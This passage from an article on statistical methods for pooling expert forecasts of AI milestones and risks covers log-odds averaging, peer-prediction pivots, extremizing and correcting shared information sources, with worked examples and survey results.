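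The log-odds scale always produces a probability between 0% and 100%, but answers of exactly 0% or 100%, which many respondents gave in the AI Impacts survey, cause problems. Adamczewski explains that a single 0% among otherwise ordinary answers makes the log-odds average 0%. Answers slightly above zero also lower it a lot. The average of 1% and 10% is 5.5% on the ordinary scale and about 3.2% in log-odds. If the 1% answer drops to 0.1%, the ordinary average barely changes, but the log-odds average falls to 1%.

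Setting a minimum for individual answers would keep the pooled forecast from collapsing to zero, but the result depends heavily on the minimum chosen. Adamczewski had to limit every answer to between roughly 10% and 90% to make log-odds averages of the AI Impacts forecasts resemble the ordinary averages. A 10% minimum would make no sense for a catastrophe that the median expert thinks has a 1% chance. Averaging the probabilities first and converting only the averages to log-odds is safer, since the average is zero only if everyone answers 0%.

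Peker and Wilkening (2024) use a related method in *Robust Recalibration of Aggregate Probability Forecasts Using Meta-beliefs*, but average the forecasts before correcting them. They plot each person's peer prediction against their own forecast, fit a straight line and find the point on it where the two are equal. This point estimates what people would forecast if they had only the shared information. They then move the average forecast away from this point in log-odds, by 1.5 or 2 times the distance between the two.

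If the average forecast is 5%, the average peer prediction is 9% and the line has a slope of one half, the estimate of the shared information is 13%. Moving the forecast away from that estimate lowers it to about 1.1% or 0.65%, well below the result of either pivot in log-odds.

Peker and Wilkening compared this with a minimal pivot, clipped to the range from 0% to 100%, on 908 questions. Their method's average squared error was about 0.03 lower. It did better on science statements and on whether each US state's largest city is its capital, but was about as accurate as the pivot on art prices and American football trivia. They had to leave out two further questions because the estimated starting point wasn't a valid probability. The results are encouraging for log-odds, but none of the questions was about the distant future, and the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the scale because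 the method also differs from a pivot in the size of its correction.

### Probabilities that fall over time

An event can't be less likely to have happened by 2045 than by 2040. Pivoting each year separately can break this rule. Suppose respondents give an average of 30% for 2040 and 32% for 2045, and expect the averages to be 20% and 29%. The neutral pivot gives 50% for 2040 and 38% for 2045, which implies a chance of −12% that the event happens between the two dates.

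Quartiles can go wrong in the same way. Suppose a forecast has a lower quartile of 2039 and a median of 2050, and people expect others to give the same lower quartile but a median of 2056. The neutral pivot leaves the lower quartile at 2039 and moves the median to 2038, so the date with a 25% chance comes after the date with a 50% chance.

LEAP checks individual answers for this kind of inconsistency. Murphy and colleagues remove a forecaster's answer if its quartiles are out of order, and they move answers outside the possible range to the nearest limit. These and similar checks affect less than 1% of forecasts. But a pivot can produce an inconsistent curve even when every respondent's answers pass these checks, so the organiser also needs to check the pivoted results.

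One repair is to average neighbouring results that are in the wrong order, which gives 44% for both 2040 and 2045. This removes the contradiction with the smallest total squared change to the two results.

Another repair is to pivot the chance that the event happens in each period if it hasn't happened already. In the example, that chance between 2040 and 2045 is 2.9% according to the average forecasts and 11.3% according to the peer predictions. Pivoting each period's chance in log-odds and then combining the results gives about 56% for both years, with a tiny rise between them. Probabilities built this way can never fall over time. However, the two repairs differ by 12 percentage points, and the pivoting model gives no reason to prefer either one.

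### Why a pivot of medians has no guarantee

The formulas for f̄ and ḡ work because the mean of many weighted averages is the weighted average of the means. Medians don't have this property, and private errors that average zero may not have a median of zero.

Suppose the shared information correctly points to 2050. Each expert also has a private clue and gives it half the weight. Most of the clues point too early, but a few point much too late, with a mean of 2050 and a median of 2040. The mean forecast and the mean peer prediction are both 2050, so a pivot of means correctly leaves the forecast at 2050.

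The median forecast, however, is 2045 and the median peer prediction is 2047.5. Pivoting these medians gives 2042.5 with the minimal pivot and 2040 with the neutral pivot. The median forecast was already five years too early, and the neutral pivot doubles that error, which the theorem rules out for means.

A pivot of medians can also miss a correction it should make. If 60% of respondents know only the shared information, which points to 2048, they will give 2048 as both their forecast and their peer prediction. Both medians are then 2048 and the gap is zero, whatever the other 40% know.

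If the answers are spread symmetrically around their centre, the mean and the median agree and this problem disappears. Forecast waiting times are rarely symmetric, because they can't be less than zero but can run to centuries. An organiser who has only dates could cap both the forecasts and the peer predictions at, say, 200 years and then use means. The cap prevents a few huge answers from dominating the means, but it also changes the quantity the survey estimates.

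### Asking for a year or for a probability

Averaging probabilities solves the problems of "never" and enormous answers, but asking for a probability by a given year tends to produce later forecasts than asking for a year. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, half of the respondents gave the years by which machines would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of outperforming workers at every task. The other half gave the chances of this happening within 10, 20 and 40 years. According to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the combined forecast reached 50% after 17 years in the first group and after 34 years in the second.

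This difference also appeared in earlier surveys. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports the 2016 survey, found that the form of the question affected every forecast, and that existing research did not clearly show which form was more accurate. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) found that asking for a year made timelines 57% shorter in a 2019 survey. AI Impacts gives both forms equal weight.

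A difference of 17 years is larger than most plausible pivots. In the pivoting model, the gap between forecasts and peer predictions is at most a quarter of the distance between the shared and the private information. The two kinds of information would therefore have to imply dates at least 68 years apart for the minimal pivot to move a forecast by 17 years, or at least 34 years apart for the neutral pivot to do so. Pivoting also doesn't remove a shift caused by the form of the question if that shift affects forecasts and peer predictions equally.

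Using different forms for the two questions would be much worse. Suppose the first question asks for a year and the peer question asks about probabilities. Even if nobody has any private information, the answers might correspond to waits of 17 and 34 years. The minimal pivot would then give a wait of zero, and the neutral pivot would put the milestone 17 years in the past.

Describing the milestone differently can have an even larger effect. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the 50% date for machines being able to do every occupation was 69 years later than the date for every task, although a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Respondents who answered about occupations had first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have made full automation seem harder. Adamczewski found seven papers that cited at least one of the two dates,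 and six of them gave only the date for tasks. People who learned about the survey from these papers might repeat the date for tasks when asked to predict their colleagues' answers about occupations.

The form of the question may also affect the gap between people's forecasts and what they expect others to forecast. Dreksler and colleagues asked respondents to give their own forecasts and predict other people's. Judging by medians, respondents tended to expect earlier forecasts than people gave. But when the questions asked for years, both AI researchers and the public predicted their own group's timeline accurately. Pivoting the medians would therefore have changed the researchers' year forecasts very little, but might have shifted their probability forecasts toward later dates.

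The form of the question had less effect on the forecasts themselves in that survey. After fitting curves to everyone's answers, Dreksler and colleagues found no significant difference between the median dates from the two forms. But the answers about the end of the century differed. Among researchers who gave years, the median date for a 90% chance was 2100, while among those who gave probabilities, the median chance by 2100 was 70%. Dreksler and colleagues suggest that the missing "never" option may have made the year forecasts too early. An organiser who uses both forms should pivot each one separately before combining them, so that readers can see whether the corrections shift the forecasts in the same direction.

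## Other ways to correct for shared information

Pivoting is one of several methods that use peer predictions, and an organiser without peer predictions can still adjust a pooled forecast in other ways. When experts share nearly all their information, most of these methods, like pivoting, either correct very little or magnify small mistakes in the experts' answers. A few simpler remedies, such as correcting a faulty source, work better then because they don't depend on private information.

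### Using each person's pair of answers

Individual answers can determine the private share x, because in the pivoting model each person's peer prediction lies a fraction x of the way from the shared value to their own forecast. A pivot uses only two averages, which aren't enough to determine x.

*Boosting the Wisdom of Crowds Within a Single Judgment Problem* describes *knowledge weighting*, which gives people different weights in the average. The analyst chooses weights that bring the weighted average of the peer predictions as close as possible to the actual crowd mean, then applies the same weights to the forecasts. The idea, as Peker explains it, is that a weighted crowd that predicts other people's forecasts well may also predict the outcome well.

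In the earlier milestone example, the shared information points to 2048, the private clues average 2036 and x is 0.5. Suppose half the crowd forecasts 2040 and expects an average of 2044, while the other half forecasts 2044 and expects an average of 2046. The crowd mean is 2042, which is earlier than anyone expected. To make the weighted average of the peer predictions equal 2042, the analyst must give the 2040 forecasters a total weight of 2 and the 2044 forecasters a total weight of −1, since 2 × 2044 − 2046 = 2042. Applying the same weights to the forecasts gives 2 × 2040 − 2044 = 2036, the true date.

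This works for any x in the model. Each peer prediction is (1 − x)s plus x times the person's forecast, and the crowd mean is (1 − x)s + x·t̄. If the weighted peer prediction equals the crowd mean, the weighted forecast must equal t̄. Knowledge weighting therefore makes the full correction, which a pivot can make only if the organiser knows x. The weights can be negative, so the result can fall outside the range of the forecasts. On some questions, Peker and Wilkening got knowledge-weighted probabilities below 0% or above 100%.

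The method fails when people's peer predictions barely differ. In the earlier crowd of 300 with x = 0.05, the forecasts had a standard deviation of 2.6 years. People's peer predictions would have a standard deviation of only seven weeks, and nobody guesses their colleagues' average that precisely. If the peer predictions had random errors with a standard deviation of five years, an estimate of x from them would have a standard error of 0.11, about twice x.

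Peker's *surprising overshoot* method avoids extreme results by always choosing one of the forecasts. It relies on another consequence of the model: in a large crowd, a person's peer prediction is above the crowd mean exactly when their own forecast is above the truth. The share of forecasts that are too high therefore equals the share of peer predictions above the crowd mean, which can be calculated before the truth is known.

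Suppose a large crowd consists of ten equal groups, again with x = 0.5 and a true date of 2036:

| Forecast | 2030 | 2034 | 2038 | 2040 | 2042 | 2042 | 2044 | 2046 | 2050 | 2054 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer prediction | 2039 | 2041 | 2043 | 2044 | 2045 | 2045 | 2046 | 2047 | 2049 | 2051 |

The crowd mean is 2042. Only 40% of the forecasts are later than that, but 80% of the peer predictions are. This difference, the "overshoot surprise", shows that the mean is too late. If 80% of the forecasts are too late, the truth lies just after the earliest 20%, so the method picks 2034. That is two years too early, while the mean is six years too late.

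Peker tested the method on 48 of the biased coins described earlier. In crowds of more than 30, it had the lowest average error of the methods tried and reduced error by 30% to 50% compared with the mean or median. Its advantage of about 7% over the minimal pivot in large crowds was not statistically significant. On yes-or-no questions, it did best when people disagreed strongly. When forecasts are tightly clustered, every forecast the method could choose is close to the mean.

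With x = 0.05, perfect answers would still lead to a large correction. Nearly all the peer predictions would be later than the crowd mean of 2047.4, so the method would choose the earliest of the 300 forecasts, probably around 2040. But if the peer predictions had random errors of five years, only about 55% would be later than the mean. The method would then choose a forecast only about four months earlier than the mean, leaving nearly all of the 11.4-year error. That is still safer than a pivot of 20, which can miss by decades.

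### A vote and a prediction of the vote

For a question with a few possible answers, an organiser can ask people to vote and to predict how others will vote. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes choosing the answer that gets more votes than people predicted, called the "surprisingly popular" answer.

They illustrate it by asking whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes because it is a large, historic city, but the capital is Harrisburg. Suppose everyone starts from even odds and knows that 90% of people would vote yes if Philadelphia were the capital and 60% would if it weren't.

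Someone who leans towards yes should give Philadelphia a 60% chance of being the capital, because 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 0.6, and predicts that 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 60% = 78% will vote yes. Someone who leans towards no should give it a 20% chance, because 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.4) = 0.2, and predicts that 66% will vote yes. Philadelphia isn't the capital, so 60% vote yes, and the average prediction is 73.2%. "Yes" wins but gets fewer votes than predicted, so "no" is the surprisingly popular answer.

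Across 490 questions about capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices, the surprisingly popular rule made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. The art results show shared-information bias. Most 20th-century artworks are cheap, so people who don't recognise a work sensibly guess a low price, and majority voting counts that shared fact once for each of them. For a $100,000 work, the average art professional had a 30% chance of correctly saying it was worth more than $30,000, but a majority of the professionals did so only 10% of the time. The rule in effect lowered the share of votes needed for a high price from 50% to about 25%.

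The rule produces an answer rather than the probability that people usually need from AI surveys. *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (McCoy and Prelec, 2017) develops the rule into a model that gives each possible answer a probability.

Neither version helps much if private evidence hardly affects the vote. Suppose 62% would vote yes if yes were right, and 60% if it were wrong. People would predict about 61%, one point from the expected vote either way, while chance alone would typically move the vote of 300 people by nearly three points. If the shared evidence is so strong that everyone votes yes whatever else they know, everyone will also predict a unanimous vote, so the vote will not differ from the prediction.

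The rule can also mislead when experts make the same mistake about what their colleagues believe. In the NLP Community Metasurvey, researchers greatly overestimated how many of their colleagues believed in scaling. The rule would treat this as strong evidence against scaling, even if the researchers had simply misjudged one another.

### Dividing out what everyone knows

Chen and colleagues tested a method at Hewlett-Packard in which the organiser asks people directly about shared information. Each participant divides 100 betting tickets among the possible outcomes, then places a second set of bets on what they think everyone in the room knows. The organiser divides each person's probabilities by the ones implied by their second set of bets, multiplies the results across people and rescales them to add up to 100%. If ten people all say 60% because they read the same article, and all report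 that the article implies 60%, the division removes the article's effect from every forecast, and the organiser can then count it once.

Five sessions, each with nine to eleven Stanford students, tested the method. A computer chose one of ten outcomes, labelled A to J, and filled a virtual urn with three balls for that outcome and one for each of the others. Participants saw a few random draws, some private and some public. The next table shows how far each method's probabilities were from those of someone who had seen every draw. A score of 0 is perfect, and 100 is no better than giving all ten outcomes the same probability.

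| Public draws | Multiplying without correction | Dividing by reported public information | Dividing by actual public information | Best participant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two, seen by all | 157 | 62 | 21 | 70 |
| Two, seen by all | 205 | 56 | 18 | 65 |
| One, seen by all | 152 | 43 | 22 | 62 |
| One, seen by half | 60 | 50 | 44 | 67 |
| Everyone saw one of two different draws | 58 | 66 | 31 | 77 |

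Without a correction, multiplying the forecasts together gave a worse result than a forecast made with no information in three of the five sessions. The correction improved the forecast in four sessions and beat the best participant in all five. It made the forecast slightly worse when different people had seen different public draws, which is probably the most realistic case for an AI survey. The large gap between reported and actual public information shows that participants struggled to say what everyone knew, even when it was only one or two draws from an urn.

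Such mistakes would be much more damaging in a large survey. Suppose 100 people have no private evidence, so they all forecast the 60% that their shared information implies. If they all report that it implies 58%, dividing each person's forecast odds by their reported shared odds leaves about 1.09 to 1 in favour of the event. Multiplying these 100 results together gives odds of about 3,900 to 1, so a two-point mistake would turn 60% into near certainty.

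### What peer predictions can guarantee

Some of these failures come from particular methods, but others come from the limits of the forecasters' answers. The next table adds cases to Kong's comparison of two forecasters, described earlier. It shows how far, in percentage points, the best possible rule can be in the worst case from the forecast of someone who has all the evidence. These distances apply when people answer honestly and use their evidence correctly.

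| Forecasters | Without peer predictions | With peer predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Two, one of whom knows everything the other knows | At least 15 | 0 |
| Two with independent evidence | At least 15 | Between 3.8 and 5 |
| A very large crowd with independent evidence | At least 30 | Approaches 0 |

"Independent" here means that once we know the outcome, learning one person's evidence doesn't help us predict another's. The peer predictions help because they reveal the belief that everyone started from. In the two-person case, the same limits apply if both people also share a piece of evidence, so shared information alone does not rule out good pooling.

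In other cases, no rule can combine the experts' evidence using only their answers. Suppose an event happens only if two coins land on different sides, and each of two people sees one coin. Together they know the answer, but each forecasts 50%, expects the other to forecast 50%, and would give the same answer to any further question about expectations. Kong uses this example to show that even an endless series of such questions can fail to reveal what the forecasters know. An AI forecast could have the same structure if one expert knew a fact about chips, another knew a fact about algorithms, and neither fact alone would change the forecast, so the experts would have to tell each other the facts.

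### Making probabilities more extreme

An organiser without peer predictions can still *extremize* the average probability, which means pushing it away from a chosen starting point. This is the standard correction for the underconfidence that comes from averaging forecasts based on different evidence.

*Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* disputes the usual explanation for the mean's error, which is that it counts shared information too many times. Suppose two analysts forecast the combined revenue of three AI companies. Both know that the first company will beat expectations by $3 billion. Only one analyst knows that the second will beat them by $1 billion, and only the other knows that the third will beat them by $2 billion. The analysts forecast surpluses of $4 billion and $5 billion, which average $4.5 billion, but the true surplus is $6 billion. The average includes the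 shared $3 billion in full but only half of each private amount.

In the earlier example, the hundred researchers' report and clues were all estimates of one date, so more clues should have reduced the weight on the report. Here, the analysts know separate parts of a total, so learning about one company doesn't make the others matter less. A pivot can work in both cases. Each analyst expects the other to forecast only the shared $3 billion, so the minimal pivot is 2 × 4.5 − 3 = $6 billion, which is correct. The neutral pivot gives $7.5 billion, which is as far off as the mean of $4.5 billion.

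Baron and colleagues give another reason for extremizing, which doesn't depend on how information is distributed among the forecasters. Someone whose best answer is 98% can err upwards by at most two points but downwards by much more. Random mistakes therefore pull the average towards 50%.

The usual way to extremize is to raise the odds to a power. According to Peker and Wilkening, Baron and colleagues estimated that the best power was between 2.5 and 3, depending on the forecasters' expertise. A forecast of 60%, or odds of 1.5 to 1, becomes 73% with a power of 2.5 and 77% with a power of 3. The forum post *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* points out that the organiser has to choose the power, and so risks choosing one that just happened to fit past data.

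The right power depends on how much information people share. In the earlier example of ten people who each say 60%, the right power is 10 if their evidence is separate, but 1, which leaves the average unchanged, if they have all read the same article. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017), an early version of a 2022 paper by Lichtendahl and colleagues, finds that extremizing doesn't help much when teams share information well, as superforecasters do. That is a reason not to use a standard power on a panel forecasting AI.

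If people who share their information are also overconfident, the average needs the reverse correction. Suppose an article justifies a probability of 70%, but its readers all say 80%. The average is just as overconfident as each reader, and the right power is about 0.6, which moves it back towards 50%. When people have separate evidence, the caution that comes from averaging can offset their individual overconfidence.

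### Choosing the starting point

*Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean*, a paper on pooling probabilities, describes extremizing as a move towards the nearest extreme or, more precisely, away from a prior probability. Many applications use 50% as that prior, but 50% has no special meaning for most AI questions. Suppose a panel gives an AI catastrophe an average probability of 5%. Extremizing away from 50% with a power of 2.5 lowers that average to about 0.06%. If the organiser instead uses a base rate of 1% as the prior, the same correction raises the 5% to about 39%.

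The direction of a pivot depends on what the respondents expected the average forecast to be. If they expected 4%, the minimal pivot gives 6%, and if they expected 6%, it gives 4%. An extremizing rule can move the same forecast in the opposite direction, because it compares the forecast with a number the organiser chose, while a pivot compares it with what the respondents thought others would say.

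Peker and Wilkening tested which direction is better. Their method, described earlier, extremizes away from an estimate of what people would forecast from shared information alone. On their 908 questions, people tended to lean towards "true", and the average probability was above 50% for 263 false statements. Extremizing away from 50% made all 263 forecasts worse, while their method correctly lowered 223 of them. However, it also wrongly lowered the forecasts for 146 of the 415 true statements with averages above 50%. Their method moved 701 forecasts in the right direction, compared with 624 for extremizing away from 50%. With powers of 2.5 and 3, its average squared error was about 0.06 lower.

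Those gains came from science statements and state capitals, where many people share a mistaken belief and a few know the correct answer. On art prices and American football trivia, the two ways of extremizing were about equally accurate.

Scarce private information remains a problem even with the right starting point. In the milestone crowd with x = 0.05, the mean of 2047.4 is only 0.6 years from the shared date of 2048. Moving the mean twice that distance further from 2048 gives 2046.2, almost the same as the neutral pivot. The estimate of the shared belief can also fail, as it did for the two questions that Peker and Wilkening left out. Almost everyone gave the same answer to those questions, probably with very little private information, so random errors in the peer predictions dominated the estimate.

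### Wider error bars and different respondents

If no formula can correct the forecast reliably, an organiser can at least report how uncertain it is. The effective number of forecasters, introduced at the start, gives the right error bar if the correlation between errors is known. When forecasters share nearly all their information, a simpler approach is to make the error bar about as wide as one for the shared sources themselves. With x = 0.05, the crowd mean keeps 95% of any error in the shared information. If that information is typically off by 12 years, the mean is typically off by at least 11.4 years, however many people answer.

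Individual experts' ranges are a useful starting point, because experts who share much of their information may together know little more than one of them does alone. These ranges may still need widening, since the revenue ranges in the AI Digest survey contained the answer much less often than respondents expected.

Recruiting people with different evidence can reduce the error itself. In the earlier example, a hundred researchers had all read one report. If the report and each researcher's private clue typically miss by ten years, the average of the hundred forecasts typically misses by five years, nearly all of it because of the report. If ten more people joined who hadn't read the report but had equally good clues of their own, the average of those ten forecasts alone would typically miss by only 3.2 years.

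Simply adding the ten newcomers to the crowd would lose most of this benefit, because they would make up only 10 of 110 respondents. The typical error would fall from 5.0 years to 4.6. If the organiser averaged each group separately and gave the two averages equal weight, the error would fall to 3.0 years. Grouping people by source prevents a report from gaining influence just because many respondents have read it.

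Survey organisers could form the groups by asking people which source affected their forecast most. LEAP staff already had some of this information for the Millennium Prize question, because many people with high forecasts named the DeepMind statement in their written reasons. The organisers would also need to trace each source to its origin, since three news articles about one METR result should count as one source.

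Weighting groups equally can make the average less accurate if a small group is much less reliable. In the example, equal weights improve on the original average as long as the newcomers' average typically misses by less than 8.7 years. A single careless respondent with an unusual source shouldn't get half the weight. Grouping also requires people to rely on different sources. These can all be public, as long as several are independent and different people use them. If everyone has read all the sources and combined them in the same way, there are no groups to separate.

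### Correcting the shared source

An organiser who discovers an error in a shared source can correct for it directly, and this works best when nearly all the information is shared. The crowd mean gives the shared information a weight of 1 − x, so if the date implied by that information is five years too late, the mean is too late by 5(1 − x) years. The correction is 4.75 years if x is 0.05 and 4 years if x is 0.2. It hardly depends on x, whereas a full pivot has to be four times larger when x is 0.05 than when x is 0.2.

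In practice, respondents use several sources, and the organiser has to know how strongly the faulty one affected their forecasts. That was hard to tell for the out-of-date revenue figure in the AI Digest survey, but an experiment could have helped to estimate it. An organiser could show a figure to a randomly chosen half of the respondents and compare the two groups' forecasts, or show each half a different genuine figure. If the two figures differ by 10% and the average forecasts by 8%, then a later correction to the figure should change the forecasts by about four-fifths as large a percentage.

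Asking forecasters again is better still when there is time. When METR published its new time-horizon result shortly before LEAP's survey closed, the organisers could have shown it to everyone who had already answered and invited them to revise their forecasts. No correction to a source, including this one, would help with a breakthrough that no source had foreseen.
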